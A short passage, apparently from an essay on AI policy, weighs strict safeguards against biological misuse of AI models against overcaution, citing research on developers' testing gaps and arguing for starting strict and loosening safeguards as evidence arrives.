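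Taken too far, this reasoning would justify restricting almost any model, because a large enough imagined loss outweighs any small probability. Developers need some estimate of how much a restriction would reduce the danger. Safeguards don't always work, and each company's safeguards cover only its own models. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that four of the eight developers they examined had published nothing on whether they had tested for biological risk. An attacker who can get similar help from an unprotected model loses little when another company tightens its rules.

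Still, a company can usually correct excessive caution, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in August, but it can't undo an outbreak. This favours starting with strict safeguards when the evidence is ambiguous and loosening them as better evidence arrives, provided that someone collects it.
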